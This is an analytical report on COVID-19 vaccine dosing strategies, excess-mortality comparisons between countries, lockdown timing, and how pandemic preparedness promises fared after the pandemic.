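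The legal obstacle was easily removed. Lim (2025), who chaired the JCVI's work on COVID-19, explains in *Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim* that British health workers often use fully licensed vaccines in ways that differ slightly from the licence. But Pfizer's vaccine had only a temporary authorization, which ruled this out for mass vaccination. Lim says the MHRA reviewed the matter and changed the instructions to say the doses should be "at least" three weeks apart. The government announced the new policy on 30 December, eight days after Van-Tam's letter.

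The evidence for delaying the second dose was much better for AstraZeneca's vaccine than for Pfizer's. AstraZeneca volunteers who had waited longer for their second dose seemed to be better protected, while Pfizer had tested only a gap of about three weeks. Van-Tam's notes, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), show that he judged from first principles that a delay would not harm Pfizer's vaccine. This was reasonable, since longer gaps often strengthen the response to other vaccines. When he and Whitty called Pfizer on 29 December, the company understood the public health case but could not endorse it.

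Whitty and his colleagues then argued in a letter to the medical profession that for every 1,000 people who got a second dose in January, another 1,000 would miss a first dose that would probably give them at least 70% protection. The BMJ's *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* (2021) estimated that every 260 to 330 first doses given to people over 80 would prevent one death.

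Many doctors objected because delaying second doses broke a promise. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus COVID-19 vaccine letter from the Chief Medical Officer* (2021) told health boards to move second appointments scheduled after 4 January to the twelfth week after the first dose. BBC News' *Covid* reported that the British Medical Association, a doctors' union, called such cancellations "grossly unfair". Other professional bodies, including the Royal College of Physicians, supported the delay. Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who often criticised the government, said in *IndependentSAGE comment on proposal to reschedule second dose* (2021) that the decision was "finely balanced" and justifiable only if accompanied by strong measures to suppress infections.

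### Canada follows and the United States refuses

Canada imported all its vaccine and had little of it that winter. In early March 2021, its national advisory committee recommended waiting up to four months between doses, citing emerging evidence of protection from the first dose. The country's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, objected that this amounted to an experiment on the whole population. In May, Canada overtook the United States in the share of people with at least one dose, and in July it did so in the share with two. This was partly because Americans were more reluctant to be vaccinated.

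In the United States, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn and the agency's head of vaccines, Peter Marks, rejected both kinds of dose-sparing on 4 January 2021. They called the proposals "premature and not rooted solidly in the available evidence" (Patient Care, *FDA warns health care professionals against changes to authorized dosing schedules*). Their main scientific objection was that the trials could not establish the "depth or duration of protection" from one dose (Drug Topics, *FDA warns against changes to authorized dosing schedules of COVID-19 vaccines*, 2021).

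The government did give up its reserve. In January President-elect Biden promised to release nearly every available dose, according to a CNN report cited in Econlib's *Biden approves first dose first*. Americans were still supposed to get their second dose after three or four weeks, so this was not first doses first, despite the title. The CDC soon allowed a gap of six weeks, but only when the normal schedule was not feasible.

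Anthony Fauci told the Washington Post in March that he still opposed a longer delay between doses. He questioned how long one dose would protect people, especially against new variants, and thought a change of advice would be hard to explain. By then American supply was growing quickly, so delaying second doses would have gained less than in January.

### How the objections fared

Delaying the second dose strengthened the immune response, despite worries that an untested schedule would weaken the vaccines. In people over 80, a second Pfizer dose after 12 weeks produced antibody levels 3.5 times as high as one after three weeks, according to *Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity*. In *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023) cite a study comparing gaps of 12 and four weeks. The longer gap raised neutralising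 antibodies, which block the virus from entering cells, 1.4-fold for Pfizer's vaccine and 2.4-fold for AstraZeneca's. They calculated that this would raise two-dose efficacy against symptomatic Alpha infection from 82% to 88% for Pfizer and from 66% to 80% for AstraZeneca.

Studies of actual infections also supported a longer gap between doses. An analysis of AstraZeneca's trials found an efficacy of 82.4% with a gap of at least 12 weeks and 54.9% with a short one, Newsday reported, although the researchers had not assigned the gaps at random. In British Columbia and Quebec, Danuta Skowronski and colleagues found that two mRNA doses protected people better when given at least seven weeks apart. In February 2022 the CDC said that an eight-week gap might be best for some people, partly because a longer gap may reduce the risk of heart inflammation in young men.

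People's protection while they waited depended on the variant. Public Health England's estimates for the Pfizer vaccine can be compared with the break-even point.

| Outcome and variant | One dose | Two doses | Break-even for one dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic illness, Alpha | 48% | 94% | 47% |
| Symptomatic illness, Delta | 36% | 88% | 44% |
| Hospital admission, Alpha | 83% | 95% | 48% |
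| Hospital admission, Delta | 94% | 96% | 48% |

The advocates' figure of 80% protection from one dose was about right for hospital admissions but too high for symptomatic illness, though other English data put one-dose protection against Alpha at 60 to 70% in older people. One-dose protection against mild Delta infections fell below the break-even point. Britain cut the interval between doses to eight weeks in May 2021, as Delta spread. Waning mattered less, because protection in older people lasted at least several weeks after the first dose.

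Some virologists feared that variants able to escape the vaccines would evolve in millions of partially protected people. Sarah Cobey, Marc Lipsitch and colleagues replied that preventing more infections would also give the virus fewer chances to mutate. Nothing since suggests that the delay produced a dangerous variant. Delta appeared in India before vaccination began there, and scientists first found Omicron in southern Africa, where few people had been vaccinated. But a few variants are too small a sample to show that the fear was groundless.

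Missed second doses were a minor problem in Britain, where about nine in ten people with a first dose had received a second by the end of 2021. Public confidence in vaccination also held up. The Office for National Statistics found that the share of British adults who had been vaccinated or would probably accept a vaccine rose from 78% in December 2020 to 94% in March 2021.

Keeling and colleagues estimated that the longer interval prevented 4,000 to 9,000 deaths and 32,000 to 72,000 hospital admissions in England by September 2021. Lim cites another model's estimate of 10,100 deaths averted. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what people would otherwise have done. Keeling's team assumed that England would have reopened on the same dates even with fuller hospitals, which probably overstates the benefit. Keeling and one of his co-authors had also modelled the choice for the JCVI, so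 their estimate was not an independent check.

*Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose* (Moghadas, Vilches and colleagues, 2021) simulated a nine-week delay in the United States. In the simulation, the delay prevented about one more death per 30,000 people than the standard schedule, or about 11,000 nationwide. With Pfizer's vaccine, it clearly reduced infections only if protection from the first dose lasted. In another model, described by UCLA Anderson Review, a delay lowered the next peak but led to more cases in total because the population took longer to reach full protection.

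The American refusal was therefore probably a mistake, but it led to far fewer deaths than a simple comparison of 80 million with 47.5 million suggests. It was also a common mistake. Several European countries stretched the gap between doses to about six weeks, but Keeling and colleagues note that very few copied Britain's twelve-week gap.

### Smaller doses

The break-even rule also applies to fractional dosing, since half doses are worthwhile if they give more than half the protection of full ones. Moderna's vaccine was the obvious candidate because it had 100 micrograms of mRNA per dose, compared with Pfizer's 30. In Moderna's first trial, two 25-microgram doses gave younger adults about a third as much neutralising antibody as two full doses, but still about as much as recovered patients had. A phase 2 trial in 600 adults found similar responses to 50 and 100 micrograms.

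Moncef Slaoui, the scientific head of Operation Warp Speed, said on television on 3 January 2021 that half doses produced an "identical immune response" in people aged 18 to 55. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA pushes back on suggestion to alter COVID-19 vaccine dosing* reported that the FDA rejected the idea the next day. The agency had a stronger case against half doses than against delayed doses, because nobody knew in January how much antibody a person needed for protection, and people who had received two half doses might have needed a third injection.

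That gap in knowledge narrowed in May 2021, when David Khoury and colleagues compared seven vaccines and found that those producing more neutralising antibody protected people better. Więcek, Ahuja and colleagues used this relationship in *Could Vaccine Dose Stretching Reduce COVID-19 Deaths?* to argue that half or even quarter doses of some vaccines would probably work well. Their 2022 journal article estimated that smaller doses could have added 450 million to 1.55 billion doses a month to the world's supply in 2021. They thought testing would cost very little by comparison, but that companies paid by the dose had little commercial reason to do it.

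Smaller doses had worked before, as Tabarrok told Congress. In 2016 yellow fever spread from Angola to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the emergency stockpile could not cover Kinshasa, a city of more than ten million. On the WHO's advice, health workers there gave more than seven million people a fifth of the normal dose. A Brazilian trial had already shown that much smaller doses produced similar immunity. In a follow-up study in Kinshasa, 98% of people who had lacked antibodies before the injection developed them. The outbreak was nearly over by the time of the campaign, so researchers could not measure directly how much disease the small doses prevented.

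The FDA took the same step when mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores, spread in 2022 and vaccine ran short. On 9 August it authorized a fifth of the normal dose, injected into the skin instead of beneath it. Its main evidence was a 2015 trial of about 500 people, which measured antibodies but not illness. A CDC study later estimated that two injections were 80% effective at the reduced dose and 89% effective at the full dose, but the estimates were so uncertain that the two may have been equally effective.

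Marks was still in charge of vaccines at the FDA, which now accepted the kind of evidence it had found inadequate in January 2021. The change may be justified because no trial had measured how well the full dose of the mpox vaccine prevented illness in people. The FDA had licensed that vaccine on the basis of antibodies and animal studies. Moderna's full dose had an efficacy of 94%, so officials risked losing a known benefit by changing it. But by mid-2021 the antibody evidence for Moderna's half dose was at least as good as the evidence for the small mpox dose, and billions of people were still waiting for a vaccine.

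### Evidence or blame?

A Marginal Revolution post, reprinted in Public Musings' *First Doses First* (2021), attributed the experts' resistance to the lopsided blame that Yudkowsky describes. The post itself describes this explanation as close to psychoanalysis, and no official has confirmed it.

Some of the resistance rested on evidence. The FDA was right in January that one-dose protection might fade, and the concern about variants proved reasonable when Delta arrived. The British committee also seemed to follow the evidence. It rejected a long interval between doses in November, adopted one when Alpha made waiting more dangerous, and shortened it when a single dose proved less effective against Delta.

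Other resistance is harder to explain that way. In November the JCVI was unsure whether it had legal permission, and a small change to its instructions settled the matter. Fauci worried about how a change of advice would look and how to explain it, but by March the British experience suggested that the public would tolerate one. American officials also demanded more evidence for a long gap between doses than for a short one. The trials had shown that two doses three or four weeks apart worked, but not that this was the best interval, and companies had chosen it partly to finish the trials quickly. In late February the FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which was 66% effective after one dose. It mattered a great deal to regulators that Johnson & Johnson had run a phase 3 trial of a single dose and Pfizer had not, but this mattered less to older people who were still unvaccinated.

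Hahn and Marks said that dose changes were reasonable questions to study in clinical trials, according to the American Medical Association's *COVID-19 vaccination*. According to Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok replied that governments should change the schedule first and adjust it as results came in, since a country that kept the short interval would learn nothing about the long one. A government could have done both by randomly assigning people to a short or long interval as they came forward. With a million people vaccinated every few days, it would have had a good answer by spring. Britain moved nearly everyone to the long interval at once, and the United States never ran a trial large enough to settle the question while vaccine was scarce.

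## How countries' overall responses compare

Every government made hundreds of decisions during the pandemic, such as whether to delay second doses or authorize a home test. To compare the overall results, researchers usually start with excess deaths. New Zealand had slightly fewer deaths than expected from 2020 to 2022, while deaths in Peru roughly doubled over the first two years of the pandemic. Excess deaths don't measure lost income, schooling or freedom, so people who weigh those losses differently can rank the same countries differently.

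### Counting excess deaths

The number of COVID-19 deaths a country reports depends on how many people it tests and how doctors fill in death certificates. In mid-2021 Peru reviewed its records and raised its official toll from about 69,000 to 180,000. Excess deaths avoid this problem because they require only a count of everyone who died:

excess deaths = actual deaths − expected deaths

The result includes people who died because hospitals were full. It also subtracts deaths that the response prevented, such as those from flu, which almost vanished in 2020.

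Expected deaths, often called the baseline, are always an estimate. Suppose a country's annual deaths fell steadily from 104,000 in 2015 to 100,000 in 2019, and 103,000 people died in 2020. The excess is 1,000 if the baseline is the five-year average of 102,000, but 4,000 if the baseline is 99,000, which assumes the decline would have continued.

Such choices can change estimates substantially. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) first calculated 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021. They found that their flexible trend line had followed a dip in the 2019 figures, which made the baseline too low. With unadjusted data and a straight line, they got 122,000. *Mortality in Frankfurt am Main, Germany, 2020–2023* reports that another team's estimate for Germany fell from 128,557 to 54,740 when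 it allowed for the ageing of the population.

The WHO team estimated 14.8 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, almost three times the number that countries had reported. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wang, Paulson and colleagues, Lancet, 2022) estimates 18.2 million and cites The Economist's figure of 18.0 million for nearly the same period. Part of the disagreement comes from missing data. Only about half of all countries had monthly national death counts, and in the WHO's African region only 6 of 47 did. Researchers had to predict deaths in the other countries from other information. The Economist's *The pandemic's true death toll* describes a machine-learning model that fills the gaps using more than 100 indicators. The magazine's range of 12.9 to 21.0 million is the widest of the three and probably best reflects how uncertain the death toll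 is.

The Lancet team's estimates also look too high for some countries with good records. The team estimated 10,400 excess deaths in Denmark, where most other methods find few or none. One of its six baseline models assumed that, without the pandemic, deaths in 2020 and 2021 would have been similar to those in 2019, which overstates the excess wherever 2019 had unusually few deaths. A later study from the same research programme, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, lowered the estimated world total to about 15.9 million.

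Countries' rankings by excess deaths are more reliable than their estimated totals. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2022), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, tried every possible choice of baseline years for 33 countries. The choice changed the totals a great deal but hardly changed the order of the countries.

### The results in eight countries

*Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimated excess deaths in 34 places by extending the 2015–2019 trend. The last column of the table shows what each total would have been if every country had the same mix of ages. It applies the paper's rates for five age groups to a standard European population, using the weights in *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026).

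| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 2020–22 | 2020–24 | 2020–24, same mix of ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −21 | −35 | −42 |
| Australia | 81 | 158 | 181 |
| Sweden | 131 | 169 | 156 |
| England and Wales | 268 | 366 | 368 |
| United States | 405 | 431 | 490 |

The United States looks worse after the adjustment because its population is younger than Europe's. Australia ends up behind Sweden, even though it kept the virus out for most of two years. Some of this gap is real, since Australians caught the virus in large numbers once the country reopened. But Australian death rates had been falling by about 2% a year, and the method assumes that they would have kept falling until 2024. If they had levelled off in 2019, the method would count about a tenth of all Australian deaths in 2024 as excess. The 2020–22 figures depend less on this assumption.

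There are no directly comparable figures for Taiwan, South Korea or Peru. Wang and colleagues estimated that South Korea had about 4 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, compared with 179 in the United States, and that Taiwan had fewer deaths than expected. Peru had 413 per 100,000 in 2020, the highest rate in the world that year. Its population is fairly young, so adjusting for age would make its record look worse.

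When two countries have similar excess mortality, the choice of baseline can change which one appears to have done better. Deaths in 2020–2022 were 4.4% above the 2017–2019 average in Sweden, which never ordered a general lockdown, and 5.0% above it in Norway, according to *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*. Defenders of the Swedish approach often cite such figures. Measured against Chen and colleagues' trend baseline, Sweden did worse, with 131 excess deaths per 100,000 people compared with 82 in Norway.

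Timing is a better reason to prefer Norway's record. About 60% of Sweden's excess deaths came in 2020, before there was a vaccine, while 80% of Norway's came in 2022. If Sweden's deaths had followed Norway's timing, roughly 7,000 people who died in 2020 would have survived that year.

Chen and colleagues found that excess deaths were followed by a statistically significant drop below normal in only three countries, Greece, Latvia and Poland, and that the drop offset no more than 21% of the earlier excess. If the victims would soon have died anyway, as some people argue, deaths should have fallen below normal afterwards.

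### Preparedness, age and trust

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second. Australia was fourth, Sweden seventh, South Korea ninth, New Zealand 35th and Peru 49th. The index did not include Taiwan.

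The two countries at the top later had some of the highest death rates among rich countries. The Index mostly measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and laws, and could not show whether leaders would use them. It did contain some warnings, such as ranking the United States near the bottom for access to health care.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, looked for better predictors of how many people caught the virus and what share of them died, using data from 177 countries up to September 2021. A population's age explained about 47% of the variation between countries in the share who died. The Index and similar scores had no meaningful association with either measure.

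Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Countries where more people said they trusted the government, or trusted one another, had fewer infections and higher vaccination rates. The researchers calculated that if people in every country trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, the world might have had 40% fewer infections. That figure assumes trust caused the difference, but countries with high trust also tend to be rich and well governed, and a government may earn trust by handling an epidemic well. The infection rates were also estimates from a model, and most of the variation in them remained unexplained.

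A 2023 study in BMJ Global Health, led by Jorge Ledesma, partly restored the case for the Index. Countries with higher scores did tend to have lower mortality once his team used excess deaths instead of reported deaths and adjusted for age. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, offer a reason earlier studies might have missed this. Better-prepared countries counted their infections and deaths more completely, which made them look worse than countries that missed theirs.

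The correction is reasonable, although some of the researchers had helped to produce the Index. The result may also partly reflect wealth, since Madden found that richer countries had much lower excess mortality. Even if the Index works on average, it failed badly for the two countries with the highest scores.

### Output, schools and liberty

World output fell by about 3% in 2020. Output fell by about 10% in Britain and 11% in Peru, but only by about 2% in Sweden and the United States, and Taiwan's economy grew. Governments borrowed heavily to support workers and firms, and public debt worldwide rose from about 84% of annual output to 99% that year.

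Lockdown orders caused only part of the economic damage, because people also avoided shops and restaurants out of fear of the virus. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare neighbouring American areas with different rules. Visits to businesses fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Bank data from the spring of 2020 show that spending fell by 29% in Denmark, which had a lockdown, and by 25% in Sweden, which did not.

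Governments had more control over schools. At the peak, closures affected around 1.5 billion students. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning, and that poorer children had lost more. Peru kept most of its schools closed for nearly two years.

Sweden kept schools open for most children under 16, and researchers there found no drop in young pupils' reading. But Swedish 15-year-olds scored about 20 points lower in maths on the international PISA tests in 2022 than in 2018, while scores in Britain and the United States both fell by 13 points. Swedish scores may have fallen for other reasons, but the comparison is a reason not to blame closures for the whole decline elsewhere.

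Restrictions on liberty are hard to quantify. Within weeks of the first lockdowns in China and Italy, governments had told 3.9 billion people to stay at home. Some countries banned religious services, visits to relatives and even long walks alone. Melbourne spent 262 days under lockdown in 2020 and 2021, and Australia stopped its citizens from leaving without permission. New Zealand rationed places in its quarantine hotels by lottery, and its High Court later found that this had unjustifiably limited citizens' right to come home. In return, most New Zealanders and many Australians lived fairly normally for much of the time that Europeans were in and out of lockdown.

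### Did governments do too much?

Princeton political scientists Macedo and Lee (2025) argue in *In Covid's wake* that governments copied Wuhan's lockdown and abandoned existing pandemic plans, which had warned that such measures were costly and might not work. They also argue that the burden fell on poorer families and on workers who could not stay at home, and that experts who objected met hostility instead of answers. According to Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025), Macedo and Lee found no evidence that school closures, stay-at-home orders and similar measures reduced mortality.

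Their criticism does not depend entirely on hindsight. Lee told Princeton SPIA (2025) that she had doubted the measures at the time because the virus "didn't look containable to me". Earlier reviews had also rated the evidence for most such measures as weak.

Countries' existing pandemic plans were written for influenza. The WHO's 2019 guidance on flu pandemics advised countries never to trace contacts, quarantine exposed people or close borders. Following the old plans would have been a mistake for Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand, which used some or all of these measures and had some of the lowest death rates in the world.

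Macedo and Lee rely heavily on comparisons between American states, where those with stricter rules did not have fewer deaths before vaccines arrived. This is weaker evidence than it seems. States tightened their rules when outbreaks became severe, so strict rules would tend to coincide with high death rates even if they worked. People in lenient states also stayed at home voluntarily, and no state could close its borders. A 2023 Lancet study of the states, also led by Thomas Bollyky, found that states with more protective mandates had fewer infections, and those with higher vaccination rates had lower death rates. It found no link between the mandates and a state's economic output.

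Their argument is strongest for schools. Closing them in March 2020 was defensible because nobody knew how much children spread the virus. But Denmark reopened its primary schools that April without a surge in cases, and much of Europe followed. Many American districts were still teaching online a year later. Dan Goldhaber, Thomas Kane and colleagues found that pupils in poor schools that stayed remote for most of the 2020–21 school year lost about half a year's progress in maths. Other countries had shown that a better policy was feasible, and the harm to children was predictable.

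### Did Britain act too late?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Britain. Its November 2025 report on political decisions found that the government did "too little, too late". According to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the report called February 2020 "a lost month" in which the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

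The Inquiry said a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*. These numbers match a 2021 study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, who fitted a model of transmission to data on hospital admissions, deaths and care homes, then reran it with lockdown a week earlier. In the model, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved as few as 10,000 lives or as many as 33,000.

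In 2021 the statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit argued that this model's assumptions about how transmission could change over time had largely determined its result. When they relaxed those assumptions, the same data suggested that infections were already falling before the lockdown began. If so, people's own caution and the advice of 16 March caused much of the fall, and the legal order contributed less than the model implied. The estimate also stops in July. An earlier lockdown would have left more people without immunity that autumn, and some of them would have died in the second wave, before they could be vaccinated.

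Wood and Wit's objection weakens the case for a compulsory lockdown more than the case for acting earlier. If voluntary measures were enough to bring infections down, introducing them a week or two sooner would also have saved thousands of lives. According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the Inquiry itself said that earlier voluntary steps might have avoided a lockdown. Macedo and Lee's criticism of long lockdowns is compatible with acting earlier, since a government that acts before infections are widespread can often use milder rules.

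Britain's delay was a failure, judged by the information available at the time. Ministers could already see that hospitals in Lombardy, Italy, were overflowing. Asking people to work from home and isolate with their households would have been a small burden compared with what followed. It is less clear that ministers should have known to order a full lockdown on 16 March, because their scientists then believed that infections were doubling every five or six days, when the true figure was probably three or four.

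### A score for Britain and the United States

One way to combine these results is to add up the costs:

total cost = (excess deaths × value per death) + lost output + lost schooling

This calculation expresses each term as a share of one year's national output. For deaths, it uses the 2020–22 rates for England and Wales and for the United States. Compared with growth forecasts made in 2019, Britain lost roughly 20% of a year's output over those three years, and the United States lost about 4%.

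The schooling term is a rough guess, based on the assumptions that losing a third of a year's learning lowers a pupil's lifetime earnings by 3%, that those earnings are worth 15 years of average output per person, and that 15% of the population is at school. The loss is then 0.03 × 15 × 0.15, or about 7% of a year's output. The figure is the same for both countries because their PISA maths scores fell equally.

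| Value of preventing one death | Total cost, Britain | Total cost, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 18 times annual output per person (ten years of life at £60,000 each) | 32% | 18% |
| 60 times (about £2 million, close to the British government's usual figure) | 43% | 35% |
| 154 times (about $10 million, the American regulators' figure) | 68% | 73% |

Britain did worse than the United States at the British government's valuation of a life, but better at the valuation US regulators use. The ranking changes when a life is valued at about 117 times output per person, or $7.6 million in the United States. This threshold depends on other assumptions, and would be about 66 times output per person if lost schooling cost the United States twice as much as it cost Britain.

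The totals do not measure the quality of each government's decisions. Some of Britain's lost output came from leaving the EU's single market in January 2021. British statisticians also counted closed schools as lost output, so the table counts part of that loss twice. The American government supported its economy with about $5 trillion of pandemic spending. It borrowed much of that money, and later taxpayers will have to service the debt.

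Some comparisons do not depend on how deaths, economic losses and school closures are weighed against each other. Taiwan had fewer deaths than Peru, its economy grew while Peru's shrank by a tenth, and its schools were open for most of 2020 and 2021. Peru had ordered one of the earliest and strictest lockdowns in Latin America, but it did little good because many people could not follow it. Most workers had informal jobs and could not afford to stay at home, and many families had no refrigerator and kept returning to crowded markets. Hospitals also ran out of oxygen.

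### The early successes and what happened to them

The places that did well in 2020 differed in their experience of epidemics, their geography and their wealth. Taiwan and South Korea had recent experience of SARS or MERS, but New Zealand, Australia and Iceland had almost none. Most were islands or, like South Korea, had no open land border. Vietnam, which shares a long border with China, was much poorer than the others and ranked 50th on the Index, yet it reported only 35 deaths that year.

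Taiwan and New Zealand both acted while infections were still few. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. New Zealand locked down on 25 March with about 200 known cases and no deaths, whereas Britain had already reported more than 300 deaths when it locked down two days earlier. Luck played a part, because many infected travellers had arrived in Britain before anyone was looking for the virus. But the governments that acted early also had to choose to impose strict measures when almost nobody was ill.

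Early success did not always last. In the spring of 2020, Czechia closed its borders and required masks before most of Europe did. At the end of June, thousands of people in Prague celebrated the end of the crisis with a dinner on the Charles Bridge. But when cases rose that autumn, the government was slow to respond. By the end of 2022, Czechia had 514 excess deaths per 100,000 people, well above the American rate.

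The places that kept the virus out eventually had to reopen. Most people there had no immunity, so the outcome depended on vaccinating the elderly first. Australia and New Zealand vaccinated late but thoroughly, and their excess deaths in 2022 were 81 and 40 per 100,000 people. South Korea's reported COVID-19 deaths rose from about 5,600 by the end of 2021 to about 32,000 a year later, still only about 60 per 100,000 people. In Hong Kong, most people over 80 were unvaccinated when the Omicron variant arrived early in 2022, and about 9,000 of the city's 7.4 million people died of COVID-19 within a few months.

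China kept its zero-COVID policy, under which officials tried to stamp out every outbreak, until December 2022. It then dropped most of its rules within days, after protests against lockdowns and while infections were already spreading. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The government had never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use, and the country reopened at the start of winter.

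Chinese officials reported about 83,000 hospital deaths between the end of zero-COVID and early February 2023. Hong Xiao and colleagues used obituaries from three Chinese universities and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the first two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. That is about 130 per 100,000 people, similar to Sweden's total for three years and a third of the American total. Judged by deaths alone, zero-COVID may still have left China better off than the United States, but it required three years of severe restrictions. Many of the deaths after it ended were avoidable, because China had had nearly two years to vaccinate its oldest citizens and had seen Hong Kong's deadly outbreak nine months earlier.

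## Preparedness reform after the pandemic

Governments made large promises in 2021 and 2022 about preparing for the next pandemic. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds up the money that followed, accuses governments of neglecting or forgetting their own plans, and treats this as a warning about AI.

A promise of reform can fail because no legislature enacts it, nobody funds it, or a later government reverses it. The main promises had quite different outcomes.

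| Promise | Enacted or agreed | Money | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US request for $88.2 billion | Never | Less than $1 billion more a year | Abandoned |
| US PREVENT Pandemics Act | December 2022 | Little | Still law, but its White House office lost nearly all its staff in 2025 |
| US mRNA vaccine projects | Contracts signed by January 2025 | About $1.1 billion | Mostly cancelled in 2025 |
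| EU health emergency authority (HERA) | September 2021 | About €3.6 billion for 2022–25 | Operating, with a shrinking budget |
| Pandemic Fund at the World Bank | September 2022 | $3.1 billion | Operating |
| Amended International Health Regulations | June 2024 | None of their own | In force for most countries, but not the US |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | May 2025 | None yet | Not open for signature |

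### The $88.2 billion request

On 28 March 2022 the Biden administration asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness. According to the White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022), $40 billion would go to developing and making vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment. The CDC would receive $28 billion, the NIH $12.1 billion, the FDA $1.6 billion and preparedness efforts abroad $6.5 billion.

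The administration wanted mandatory funding, which is provided under a standing law without a new vote each year. That would have protected the money as memories of the pandemic faded, but Congress never passed the law needed to create it.

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a $1.7 trillion spending package. President Biden signed it on 29 December 2022, according to AAMC's *Pandemic Preparedness Measures Passed as Part of FY 2023 Omnibus*. The act created a permanent pandemic office in the White House, strengthened the collection of health data and set up a pilot program to recruit infectious disease doctors by repaying their student loans. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reported that the act contained no major new money for preparedness. Republicans argued that earlier laws had already provided billions. Tom Frieden, a former CDC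 director, welcomed the act but worried that people would now think Congress had dealt with pandemics.

The LessWrong tally counts about $770 million in new funding against the $88.2 billion the administration requested. Nearly all of the $770 million is a $760 million increase for the CDC. CEI's *Omnibus Bill Throws More Money at CDC, Does Not Reform It*, from a free-market think tank, confirms that increase and puts the CDC's new budget at $9.2 billion. But the tally compares one year's increase with a five-year request. If Congress provided the same $770 million in each of the five years, the total would be about $3.9 billion, or 4% of the request.

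The tally is also too generous because much of the CDC's increase had little to do with pandemics. NACCHO, which represents local health departments, listed increases of $150 million for public health infrastructure, $75 million for data systems and $20 million for emergency preparedness grants. These come to $245 million, about a third of the total.

The 2024 budget kept the CDC at $9.2 billion (Axios, 2024). It gave $65 million more to BARDA, the federal agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs, and $15 million more to the national stockpile. It also took back $4.3 billion of COVID-19 money that Republicans called unnecessary (Axios, 2024). These corrections do not make up for the poor American record. Congress rejected the plan during the pandemic, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the rejection.

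### Cancelled vaccines and a smaller CDC

The second Trump administration cancelled some of the vaccine development that earlier administrations had funded. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 more mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It let a few late-stage contracts finish, and the cuts did not affect other uses of mRNA.

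The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". Their protection against mild infection with newer variants is fairly weak and short-lived, but they protect better against severe illness. In late 2022 one CDC study found the updated booster 57% effective against hospitalization compared with no vaccination, and another found it 84% effective in people aged 65 and over.

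The department said it would move the money to other technologies, including vaccines made from whole viruses. Funding these alongside mRNA would be sensible, for the same reason that Operation Warp Speed backed three technologies. But mRNA's great advantage in a pandemic is speed, and the department gave up its quickest option while it was still cheap to keep.

mRNA technology has survived the August cancellations. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine exactly a year after them, and Moderna and Merck then announced that an mRNA cancer vaccine had succeeded in a phase 3 trial, according to BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026).

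But the CDC issued no recommendation on who should get the new flu vaccine. AP's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* explains why. In 2025 Kennedy dismissed the expert committee that had advised the agency for 60 years and appointed a new one that included several opponents of vaccines. Medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge stopped the new committee from meeting. Doctors' associations now publish their own recommendations, and private insurers have agreed to follow them.

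The CDC also has about 30% fewer employees than in the spring of 2025, according to a union-backed analysis reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. More detailed New York Times figures, cited in Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say* (2026), show that the two centres that handle respiratory viruses and emerging diseases such as Ebola each lost about 17% of their staff, well below the agency average. But they also show that only one of the 11 people who led CDC centres in March 2025 was still there.

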